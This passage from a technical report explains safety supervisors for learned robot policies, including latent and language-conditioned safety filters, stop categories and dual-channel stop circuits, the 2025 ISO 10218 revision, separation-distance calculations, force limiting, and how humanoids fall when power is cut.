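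Millimetre errors matter because the rule allows only 5 mm of movement. A supervisor that keeps the arm 20 cm away from a person can tolerate much larger errors. But for careful work among household objects, a 1.7 cm error from a slightly misaligned camera would probably be far too large.

The method is also too slow for now. The robot needs a new decision every 0.25 seconds, but on the computer Bolla used, a check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds if the original chunk was safe and typically 5 to 8 seconds if it wasn't. Faster computers would reduce the delay, but they wouldn't fix errors in the physics. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction harmed the choice of candidate more than a median position error of 9.42 mm did.

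### Spills and hot pans

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. For example, whether an open bag of sweets spills depends on how the bag folds and how fast the robot lifts it, and there is no convenient formula for this.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a supervisor that learns such hazards from images. This latent safety filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (a latent) and predicts how an action will change it. A second network, the classifier, learns from labelled images which latents show a failure. The filter applies the reachability method from the previous section to latents instead of positions and speeds, with the classifier's score in place of the clearance. The value V turns negative once a spill is unavoidable, even if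 nothing has fallen out yet, so the filter takes over while V is still slightly positive. Each latent in the experiment contained 98,304 numbers, so another network has to approximate V.

The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles, including 150 in which the arm spilled some. They deliberately trained a bad policy using bags that they had secretly sealed, so that it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and only one sweet fell in three of those four. The filter did not interfere with a good policy. It also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags, but failed to prevent spills from stiffer M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can all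 be wrong.

More training doesn't help if the sensors can't detect the hazard. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A latent filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax rose above 72 °C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 runs. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

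A simple classifier that used colour camera images was 63% accurate when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe states equal weight, where guessing would give 50%. Its ordinary accuracy was 87%, which would have made the camera look adequate, but that score was high mainly because most states were safe.

A cheaper alternative used the infrared camera only in training. The world model learned to predict infrared images from colour images, and the finished filter used the colour camera alone. It lifted the pan in all 20 runs, but usually earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not measure when lifting was necessary.

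Their second experiment used an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The filter with only a colour camera had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that spilled rice. The researchers made it more cautious by having it intervene whenever the predicted chance reached 2%. A filter that also had a touch sensor on the gripper could use a limit of 24%.

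| Sensors | Full bottle: runs with a spill | Empty bottle: runs that the filter interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 82% |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 14% | 40% |

A higher level of caution can therefore make up for a missing sensor, but at the cost of many false stops.

Two later papers address the same problem, focusing on the world model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted latent with the one calculated from the next camera image, and making the filter more cautious as the difference grows. This should help when the world model makes visible mistakes, but not with rice inside an opaque bottle, because the images match the prediction until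 the rice falls out.

### Safety rules in plain language

The latent filters above each learned a single hazard. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter that accepts rules in words, such as "avoid the milk box". It processes the rule and the camera images with the vision-language part of π0.5, then estimates whether the proposed action would break the rule. If so, it samples alternatives and picks the closest one it rates as safe.

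In simulation, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs on a block-moving task, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72% of runs, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. Vision was only part of the problem, because a version that received exact object positions also collided in 46% of runs on the block task, although it succeeded more often.

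The filter distinguished between objects to some extent. When the researchers steered the arm towards an object on the block task, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the rule named that object and in 74% if the rule didn't. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the rule made little difference.

These tests covered only distances to obstacles and the order in which the robot picked up blocks. Extending the filter to spills would require a way to label spills during training. Tabbara and colleagues hoped VLMs could provide such labels and tested eleven of them on images of disturbed and undisturbed objects. The best one overall recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures, and several labelled nearly every image as safe. Missing failures is the worse kind of mistake here, because a supervisor trained on those labels would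 learn to treat failures as safe.

### Supervisors that share the policy's model

A learned supervisor can also lose its independence from the policy. A shared camera is already a source of common-cause failure. A shared network adds another, because both the supervisor and the policy lose any detail that the network drops from the image, even if the camera recorded it. The language-conditioned filter would have this weakness if it supervised π0.5, although in the tests it supervised simpler controllers. Some latent filters share a latent with the robot's planner, while others process the images with a separate network. A separate network makes the supervisor more independent, unless it learns from the same incomplete data.

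Park and colleagues designed their filter to read the policy's internals, because it has to know which object the robot is meant to touch so that it can treat all the others as obstacles. Like many modern networks, π0.5 contains attention heads, small components that give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. In recordings of four runs, they found that one head usually gave the most weight to the object the robot was about to reach for.

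The filter adds up this head's weights for each object over the last few images and divides by the object's visible area, so that large objects aren't chosen just because of their size. The object with the highest result becomes the target. If its lead over the next-highest object is too small, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the real target. A separate tracker updates every object's position each control period.

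Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter takes about 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each period, mostly to find and track the objects. The table below gives averages over four groups of simulated tasks. The "fixed obstacle" filter is the one described earlier that received the exact position once.

| Filter | Collisions, obstacle still | Collisions, obstacle moving | Safe success, obstacle still | Safe success, obstacle moving |
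|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 16% | 21% |
| Fixed obstacle | 21% | 71% | 59% | 26% |
| Attention-guided | 27% | 27% | 57% | 56% |

The attention-guided filter was clearly better with moving obstacles, but it also updated the objects' positions, which the fixed-obstacle filter never did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attention. A fairer test would use the same tracker with a target chosen some other way.

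The main danger is that the policy's mistakes carry over to the filter. If the policy mistook a wine bottle for the mug, the attention head would probably point to the bottle, and the filter would remove the bottle from its obstacle list just as the gripper approached it.

One of Park and colleagues' own results suggests that such failures may coincide. In 80 runs, they found that the amount of early attention on the correct object predicted whether the robot would complete its task, with an AUROC of 0.93. They see this as a useful warning signal, and it may be one. But it also means that the attention was least reliable in the runs where the policy failed, when a supervisor is most likely to be needed. A new version of the policy might also use a different head, so engineers would have to find the right one and test the filter again after each update.

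### The case for accepting a shared model

There is still a reasonable case for such a filter, because an outside system cannot directly tell which object the policy is about to touch. The instruction helps, but a robot putting a mug on a shelf should approach the mug first and the shelf later. The right moment to change the list of obstacles therefore depends on what the policy is doing, and asking a VLM in every period would be too slow. The policy has already mostly worked out which object to approach and when, and Park and colleagues expect better policies to provide clearer attention signals.

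The filter also doesn't need to be independent of the policy to be useful. Even if it sometimes shares the policy's errors, it makes violations rarer, like the filters inside the policy described in the previous section, so the robot knocks over fewer bottles.

It can't serve as the independent layer that protects people from injury. A laser scanner is better suited to that job because it can detect a person in its field without any information about the policy's planned actions.

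## The stop circuit and the distance a robot needs to stop

A laser scanner protects people only if the arm stops before they reach it, so the longer the arm takes to stop, the further away the scanner has to detect them.

### From the scanner to the brakes

Suppose a person steps into the scanner's field while a policy is moving an arm at 1 m/s. The scanner, which keeps two output signals on as long as its field is clear, switches both off. Because the loss of a signal triggers the stop, a cut cable or a dead scanner also stops the robot.

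The signals go to the safety logic, which is a safety relay or a small safety-rated controller on its own hardware. It sends a stop request to the drives, which slow the motors or remove their torque. Then the brakes in the joints close. Springs push them shut unless an electric current holds them open, so they also close in a power cut. The policy may keep outputting actions, but the drives no longer carry them out.

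If the scanner takes 60 milliseconds to respond, the logic 20 and the drives 20 (illustrative figures), the arm continues at full speed for 0.1 seconds before it starts to slow down. It might then need another 0.3 seconds to stop.

Many drives now have safe torque off built in, so removing the torque doesn't require cutting the supply. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a reference page for its drives, the built-in function is cheaper and reacts faster than external contactors. But safe torque off doesn't slow the motor, so without a brake the motor coasts for a time that depends on friction and load, and a raised arm would drop.

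### The three stop categories

The stop categories come from the standard IEC 60204-1. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains how this Danish manufacturer uses the categories on its arms:

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Safe torque off | Exceeded limits and faults |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then power goes off | Safe stop 1 | Emergency stop |
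| 2 | The motors brake the arm and power stays on | Safe stop 2 | Protective stop, for example from a scanner |

A category 0 stop can take the gripper off its planned path. The gripper moves in a straight line only while the controller coordinates the joints. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can. A lightly loaded wrist may therefore stop before a heavily loaded shoulder. If the shoulder turns three degrees further after the other joints have stopped, a gripper 0.8 m away moves about 4 cm off its line. That could be enough to hit a bottle that a safety filter was steering the arm around.

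Category 0 stops also wear the brakes, which have to turn the arm's kinetic energy into heat. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm and the brakes close once it is still. Category 0 would therefore be a poor choice for a learned policy that the supervisor has to stop many times a day. On some arms, only serious problems trigger a category 0 stop. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of collisions with three robot arms, left category 0 out of its tests on Universal Robots' UR10e because only an exceeded limit or a fault can trigger it on that arm.

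A category 1 stop relies on the drives to brake the arm, which is a weakness because the drives may be what has failed. Epson's *Safe Stop 1 (SS1)* describes a version that monitors the braking. If the tool doesn't slow down as expected, or is still moving at more than 1 mm/s after a set time, the robot switches to safe torque off immediately. Schneider Electric's definitions describe a simpler version without monitoring, in which an external timer removes the torque after a fixed delay. If that delay is half a second, an arm moving at 1 m/s that failed to brake at all would travel 50 cm before losing power, and further if it sped up.

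After a category 2 stop, the safety system checks that the arm stays where it stopped, which the robot standards call a monitored standstill. If the arm moves, the safety system cuts the power. Because the power stays on otherwise, the robot can resume quickly once the person has left, either automatically or after someone presses a reset button. An automatic restart needs some care with a learned policy, because the policy may still be outputting actions and the arm could start moving as soon as the scanner's field is clear.

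ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. After a category 2 stop, the motors can still move the arm, and the monitoring is the only protection against this. That is acceptable when someone steps into the field to collect a part. But someone may press the emergency stop because of a fault in the drives or the monitoring, and somebody may then have to reach into the machine to free a colleague.

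### Two channels that check each other

Any part of the stop circuit can fail, so most robots have two of each part. ISO 13849-1 calls this architecture Category 3, which is unrelated to the stop categories. It mainly requires that no single fault disable the safety function.

If one of the scanner's outputs fails and stays on, only the other output switches off when a person enters the field. That output's channel still removes the motors' torque, so the robot stops as usual. The safety logic then detects that the two signals differ and blocks a restart until someone repairs the scanner.

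In this example, the fault shows up only when somebody needs the stop. To find such faults earlier, many devices switch each output off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the drives to respond, and check that the signal drops. The two channels can also continuously compare measurements such as joint position. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks find.

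A rough calculation shows why finding the fault matters. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure once in 62 years on average, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The first fault can occur in either channel, and the stop is lost if the other channel fails before anyone has noticed. If the checks find every fault within eight hours, the rate is

2 × 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ × (8 × 1.84 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

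If faults stay hidden for a year, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a thousand times higher.

Both figures assume that the channels fail independently. If 2% of failures disabled both channels at once, for example through a voltage surge, those failures alone would add 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, nearly 700 times the rate with eight-hour checks. Past a certain point, protecting the channels from common causes of failure is therefore better than testing them more often.

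### What changed in ISO 10218

In February 2025, the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, received its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, the EU published references to both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law.

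The new edition names many more safety functions. Universal Robots counts 15 in Part 1, up from four, while Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* puts the number at more than 20. The table of contents in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists separate clauses for speed monitoring, monitored standstill, stopping time limits, and stopping distance limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the two editions, found no equivalent in the 2011 list for the last three or for the interlock that prevents an unintended restart.

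The more controversial change concerns the second channel. The 2011 edition required a robot's safety functions to meet performance level d and Category 3, or an equivalent under a related standard. ISO's foreword to the new edition mentions only that it clarifies the requirements for functional safety. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that a robot can now do without Category 3 if its safety functions reach level d with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that limit, a robot running around the clock would average one dangerous failure in about 258 years.

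This makes Category 2 possible, which has a single channel and a separate circuit that tests it at intervals. If the test finds a fault, the robot goes to a safe state. But if a person approaches after the channel has failed and before the next test, the robot doesn't stop.

*The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article from the chip maker Analog Devices by another committee member, explains that the figure took years of debate. To reach it with Category 2, the channel must average 62 years between dangerous failures and the tests must detect 90% of them. A simple calculation then gives 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour. The official figure is more than twice as high, presumably because the standard's model also allows for failures of the test circuit.

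The article gives two good arguments for the change. First, modern electronics can be more reliable than the mechanical parts the old rule was written for, and can test themselves more often. Second, design errors are a greater concern than random hardware failures in complex devices, and a second channel with the same design error would fail in the same situation.

The old rule was easier to check. An inspector can disconnect one channel and see whether the robot still stops, whereas a failure rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ is calculated from component data and an assumed coverage. Analog Devices also has a commercial interest in the change, which it expects to help new sensor technologies. Before the standard was published, KEBA asked in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) whether single-channel robots would follow. Universal Robots, at least, plans to keep two channels.

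Part 2 now assigns each function a default performance level, which a designer may depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions lists level d for a protective stop but only level c for an emergency stop. This seems reasonable if the protective stop has to work every time someone approaches and the emergency stop is a backup.

### How far away people have to be

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. If the person comes closer, the robot must already be stopping. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has since largely merged into ISO 10218, and Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out term by term:

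S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot is at rest. S_r is how far the robot moves during the reaction time T_r, and S_s is how far it moves during the stopping time T_s. C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If nobody measures the person's speed, the calculation usually assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Take a robot moving at 1.0 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and allowances (C, Z_d and Z_r) of 0.2 m in total. The table gives the result for two stopping times:

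| Term | Calculation | Stopping time 0.3 s | Stopping time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.6 × (0.1 + T_s) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot, reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot, braking | 1.0 × T_s / 2 | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances | C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | | **1.09 m** | **1.51 m** |

The extra 0.2 seconds adds 42 cm, of which 32 cm is the person's own walking. The braking term uses half the robot's speed because a robot that slows steadily covers half the distance it would at full speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* does the same. If the robot continued at 1.0 m/s for 0.2 seconds and then braked hard for 0.1 seconds, it would travel 25 cm instead of 15 cm in the same time.

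Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 cm to the stopping distance, compared with 21 cm for each extra 0.1 seconds of braking. A five-second check by the simulation-based supervisor described earlier would add 13 m.

The reaction time also has to be the worst case. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) measured the reaction time of systems that locate people with cameras and neural networks, using a light bulb as the signal. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. A supervisor that takes 0.1 seconds to process an image may therefore need nearly 0.2 seconds to detect a person.

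These distances still depend on the person's assumed speed. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 seconds, so the robot in the first example would need 1.65 m. Within half a metre, the calculation uses 2.0 m/s, because a person can reach out faster than they walk.

A safety filter can apply the same idea continuously. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes a barrier based on the smallest predicted distance between the person and the robot during the reaction and braking time. Using only the current distance would overestimate the clearance, as happened with the simple barrier near the wall, which did not account for braking.

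### Why stopping time is harder to bound for a learned policy

A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed path, so engineers can measure its stopping time at the fastest and most heavily loaded points. A learned policy may produce a different movement each time. It may extend the arm farther, move faster, or pick up something heavier than in any test.

All three affect the stopping time. For a rotating joint, it is approximately

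T_s = Iω/τ

where ω is the joint's speed, τ is the torque available for braking, and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the arm is to slow down. A load of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the joint contributes mr² to I. At the same joint speed and torque, doubling the reach therefore quadruples the load's contribution.

Suppose the robot in the first example stops in 0.3 seconds while carrying 3 kg. If the policy makes it pick up a 5 kg object instead, the stop takes 0.5 seconds, ignoring the arm's own mass. This alone raises the separation distance from 1.09 m to 1.51 m, so a scanner set for 1.09 m would detect the person too late. When the arm is moving downwards, some of the braking torque has to counter gravity, and the stop takes even longer.

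As with the robot at the wall, the policy could accelerate the robot before the brakes act. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the robot reaches 1.2 m/s by the end of the 0.1-second reaction time. With the same braking strength as in the first example, the separation distance rises from 1.09 m to 1.26 m. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the 2024 edition of that standard added a term for the hazard's own movement, including its possible acceleration.

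Engineers could always assume the worst case when calculating the stopping distance, with the arm fully extended, moving at top speed and carrying its maximum load. This upper bound would hold for every policy and every update, because no policy can exceed what the motors can do. But the robot could then need so much clear space that people could no longer work near it.

Monitored speed and position limits allow a shorter separation distance. The safety system measures the speed of each joint, calculates the speed of the tool, and stops the robot if the speed exceeds the limit. The engineers then need to measure stopping times only up to that speed. Position limits similarly let them measure stopping times only up to the arm's permitted reach. They also keep the arm inside the area from which the engineers measured the separation distance. If the arm could reach 40 cm beyond that area, a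 scanner set for 1.09 m would leave only 69 cm.

The arm can overshoot these limits because it needs time to stop after crossing them. At 1.0 m/s, with the reaction and braking times above, it would travel 25 cm past a position limit, so the limit must be set at least that far inside the real boundary. Speed limits need a similar margin.

A limit on stopping time is more direct. The controller has to calculate how long a stop would take at the current speed, pose and load, and slow the robot before that time exceeds the limit. The robot can move quickly with its arm folded but has to slow down as it reaches out. Universal Robots offers this function, along with limits on stopping distance, momentum and force.

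The load is harder to account for than speed or position, because the controller usually relies on a value that someone has entered. Universal Robots points out that the 2025 edition treats the load's mass and centre of gravity as safety parameters. If a policy chooses what the robot picks up, the cautious option is to enter the heaviest load the robot could lift.

A monitored speed limit protects people but may be frustrating to work with, because a robot whose policy often exceeds it will often stop. It therefore makes sense to add a safety filter that caps the speed slightly lower, for example at 0.9 m/s when the monitored limit is 1.0 m/s. The robot then rarely stops, and the drives still enforce the limit if the filter fails.

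### When contact is intended

In some tasks, a robot cannot keep a separation distance from people. A robot that hands a person a tool has to come within reach, and two people sharing a small bench with an arm will occasionally bump into it. Power and force limiting allows such contact but keeps it too weak to injure anyone.

Contact between a robot arm and a person can be transient or quasi-static, and the two kinds have different limits. In a transient contact, the arm pushes a body part that can move away. In a quasi-static contact, the arm clamps the body part against something, such as a hand against a table. IBF Solutions explains that ISO 10218-2 limits both force and pressure. Pressure matters for edges and tools because a force that is harmless from a padded arm can injure someone when it is concentrated on a small area.

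For a transient contact, a common simplification treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the impact:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is an effective mass that combines the robot's moving parts with the body part. With illustrative values of F = 150 N, k = 25,000 N/m and μ = 4 kg, v is 0.47 m/s. If the robot picks up a heavier object that raises μ to 6 kg, v falls to 0.39 m/s.

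The speed limit has to apply before contact, because a stop triggered by force usually comes too late for brief impacts like those in SafeVLA-Bench. A force-triggered stop is more useful against clamping, where the force may keep rising, but it doesn't free a trapped hand. If the brakes close with the arm pressed against the hand, someone has to push the arm away or restore power. ISO 10218-1 has a separate clause on moving a robot without drive power.

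Separation monitoring and force limiting can also work together. Bricher and Müller's robot moved fast while people were far away and, instead of stopping when they came close, slowed to a speed safe for contact. On a screwing task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified system, and the robot's separation monitoring depends on a neural network recognising people. If the network misses someone, the arm could hit them at full speed.

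Very weak robots avoid this dependence on monitoring. ISO 10218-1 now has a Class I for robots that weigh no more than 10 kg without their base, move no faster than 250 mm/s and exert no more than 50 N. Software limits don't count. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the robot itself must be incapable of exceeding these figures, and that its safety functions then need to reach only level b. For a learned policy, this is about as strong a guarantee as a designer can get, because no output can make the motors exceed the speed and force limits.

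The guarantee covers only the bare arm, not what it holds. The test for Class I applies the force over at least 0.5 cm², so 50 N produces at most 100 N/cm², which Ferraro and colleagues say is below the threshold for pain. The same force would produce 1,000 N/cm² through a screwdriver tip with an area of 0.05 cm². If the policy can pick up a screwdriver, designers have to keep sharp objects out of the robot's reach or set the limits for the sharpest object it could pick up.

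## Robots that are unsafe when the power is cut

An industrial arm's stop circuit ends by removing the motors' torque, and brakes then hold the arm in place. A humanoid, a flying drone and a car in traffic can't reach a safe state just by losing power. Their fallback controllers have to bring them to a safe state before power is cut, which requires power, sensors and working software.

A drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 km/h. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs out, so the drone has to fly somewhere and land, as the patrolling drone described earlier does when its charge runs low. A car without motor torque only coasts. If it brakes to a standstill instead, it may block a lane where other drivers don't expect a stationary car.

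ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

### A category 0 stop in mid-step

Suppose a category 0 stop cuts the power to a 1.7 m tall humanoid walking at 1 m/s, with one foot on the ground. If its joints have no brakes, its knees fold and it collapses in a direction that is hard to predict. If brakes lock the joints, it tips over its standing foot as a rigid body.

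The second case is easy to calculate by treating the robot as a uniform rod that pivots at the foot. The speed of the head when it reaches the floor follows from the conservation of energy:

v_head² = (2v)² + 3gH

where v is the walking speed at the robot's middle, H is its height and g is 9.81 m/s². The result is 7.4 m/s, or about 26 km/h, and the fall takes 0.7 seconds. A robot that weighs 68 kg releases almost 570 joules on the way down. The contact limit worked out for an arm in the previous section allowed 0.45 joules. Not all of the robot's energy would go into a person underneath it, but even one percent would be far too much.

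Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by the technology chief of FORT Robotics, warns that when cutting the power makes a robot fall, the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. FORT has a commercial interest in new kinds of safety system, but the physics supports the warning. According to Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade show that the industry didn't yet have even a basic red button that brings a humanoid to a stop. Agility's robot was moving boxes at the show in a confined area.

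### Freeze, kneel or fall

The mildest alternative is to stop walking and stay balanced. A robot in mid-step can't do this immediately, because its body is still moving forwards. In a simple model of walking, it comes to rest only if it puts a foot ahead of its centre of mass by the distance

d = v√(h/g)

where h is the height of the centre of mass. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, d is 30 cm. The standing foot may extend only 15 cm in front of the ankle, so the robot has to finish its step before it can stand still.

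A humanoid standing still with its power on resembles a robot arm in a category 2 stop, but it lacks the usual backup. If the arm moves during the stop, the safety system cuts its power. Cutting power to a standing humanoid would make it fall, and the small movements it constantly makes to balance could trigger the cut.

A robot that would fall when the power is cut can kneel or sit down first. It lowers itself into a posture that it can hold without power, and then the safety system removes the torque, much as in a category 1 stop. If the descent takes two seconds, for example, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the robot is down. The robot also needs clear, level floor, so this may not work on stairs, and it may not work while the robot is holding a heavy box.

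A robot that has already lost its balance can still influence how it falls. Synapticon, the drive maker, sells a function called Safe Active Damping, in which each drive short-circuits its motor's windings. A turning joint then generates a current that resists the movement. Synapticon's *White paper "Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots"* presents this as a way to keep the robot upright, while its *ACTILINK-JD featuring POSITRON Safety AI* describes a gradual collapse, directed away from people. The second description is more plausible because a short-circuited motor resists only while it is turning, so it can slow a collapse but can't hold up a standing robot.

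This method is attractive because it doesn't need a balance controller. Synapticon says the function is certified to performance level e, but that certification doesn't establish that a damped collapse is harmless to someone standing next to the robot.

### Trusting the controller during the stop

To stand or kneel, a humanoid needs a tilt sensor, joint sensors, a computer, drives, a charged battery and a program that turns the sensor readings into joint commands. On many recent robots, this program is a learned policy. If the robot starts behaving strangely, any of these parts could be the cause. The supervisor may therefore have to rely on the same controller it is meant to stop.

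The central difficulty with stopping a balancing robot is that it can fall when the power is cut, and nobody seems to have a complete solution. Engineers can reduce the problem by using a task policy to decide where to walk and what to pick up, and a separate controller to keep the robot upright. The supervisor can then disconnect the task policy and command the balance controller to make the robot kneel. This helps if the fault is in the task policy, which may well be the more common case, but not if it is in the balance controller or the tilt sensor.

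A further step, similar to Simplex, would be to add a small, verified balance controller with its own sensor and computer. It would probably recover from fewer states than a good learned controller, so it would have to take over earlier. It would also depend on the robot's legs, and if a knee motor failed mid-step, perhaps no controller could keep the robot upright.

Designers therefore have to plan for falls as well as stops. They can try to make a fall less harmful, and they can keep people away from where the robot could fall.

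### Learning to fall

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to limit the damage from its own falls. Their system runs alongside the normal walking controller and has two learned parts. The first, a small neural network, uses the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements to predict in under half a millisecond whether a fall is unavoidable. If it is, the second part, a control policy, takes over and moves the limbs to soften the landing.

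Simplex switches controllers while the fallback can still prevent an accident. SafeFall switches after that point, so it needs a different trigger. Its training data came from 81,920 simulated walks disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays of up to 200 milliseconds and errors in the robot's model. In each recording of a fall, the first two-thirds was labelled safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact was labelled falling. The part in between was left out of the training because nobody can say exactly when a stumble turns into a fall.

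The predictor may react before those last 100 milliseconds, but the researchers designed for a warning as short as that. With 100 milliseconds left, the rigid robot in the example above would be leaning about 65 degrees, too far to do much more than protect its head.

Compared with unprotected falls, the system reduced peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4%. It also prevented 99.3% of impacts on vulnerable parts. Meng and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.1%. This rate is presumably per run or something similar, because at 50 decisions a second, one false alarm per thousand decisions would make the robot drop to the floor every 20 seconds.

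These results are good for the robot's owner, but they are much less informative about the safety of bystanders. During training, the impact penalties covered only loads on the robot, and a given force on its head or hands counted 2,000 times as much as the same force on its torso. The policy also receives no camera images, so it can't steer a fall away from a person. It may roll towards one, since rolling spreads the impact over a longer time.

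This research usually aims to protect the hardware. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that people sacrifice an arm or leg to save their head, whereas a commercial robot goes out of service if any part breaks. A future version could penalise landing on people, but it would then need information about where they are.

*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines fall prevention, softer landings and getting up again in a single policy, and also tests it on a G1. This may well make the transitions smoother, but it removes the separate controller that could take over if the policy went wrong. A robot that has fallen during a protective stop should also stay down until someone has checked the area, so the supervisor would have to block the part of the policy that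 makes it get up.

Padding avoids most of these problems because it needs neither power nor software. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports tests of soft protectors on a humanoid, including one in which someone pushed the robot over while it danced. The researchers also trained the robot to turn as it fell so that the padded areas landed first, but they say it would need more varied training data to do this reliably in other situations. The turn also needs power, so only the padding would still work after a category 0 stop.

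### The fall zone

The separation distance for an arm assumes that the arm stays on its base. A humanoid can reach people by falling on them, so Synapticon proposes adding an extra term, the fall zone S_f:

S_humanoid = S + S_f

where S is essentially the separation distance from the previous section. This is a manufacturer's proposal and not an established rule. Synapticon says S_f depends on the robot's height and its current speed, and summarises it as "height × velocity". That can't be the whole formula, because multiplying metres by metres per second doesn't give a distance.

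A simple substitute is to assume that the robot tips over a fixed foot and reaches as far as it is tall, so S_f is 1.7 m. The table compares this with the earlier example, using the same reaction time of 0.1 seconds, walking speeds and allowances:

| Term | Robot that stops upright in 0.3 s | Robot that falls in 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 1.30 m |
| Robot, reacting | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
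| Robot, braking | 0.15 m | included in the fall |
| Fall zone | none | 1.70 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **3.30 m** |

Adding 1.7 m to the original 1.09 m gives 2.79 m, which is half a metre too short because the person keeps walking until the robot has landed, and a fall lasts longer than a normal stop.

The robot could reach farther than 3.30 m if it stumbles another step before it falls or holds a long object in front of it, but a robot whose knees fold won't reach as far as a rigid one. Either way, the distance is hard to accommodate in a workplace. A circle with a radius of 3.30 m covers 34 square metres, about nine times the area for the arm-like stop.

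The robot can also fall for reasons unrelated to an approaching person, such as a wet floor. Anyone within 1.7 m is then in danger, even if the sensors and stop circuit work perfectly. It therefore makes sense for the robot to kneel, rather than just stand still, before people come that close.

That would rule out much of the work humanoids are supposed to do. Wise pointed out that wheeled warehouse robots can rely on keeping their distance, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. In 2025 she also said that no humanoid could yet share a space with people safely. A smaller, lighter and well-padded robot might come closer to doing so, because it has less energy when it falls.

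### Where ISO 25785-1 stands

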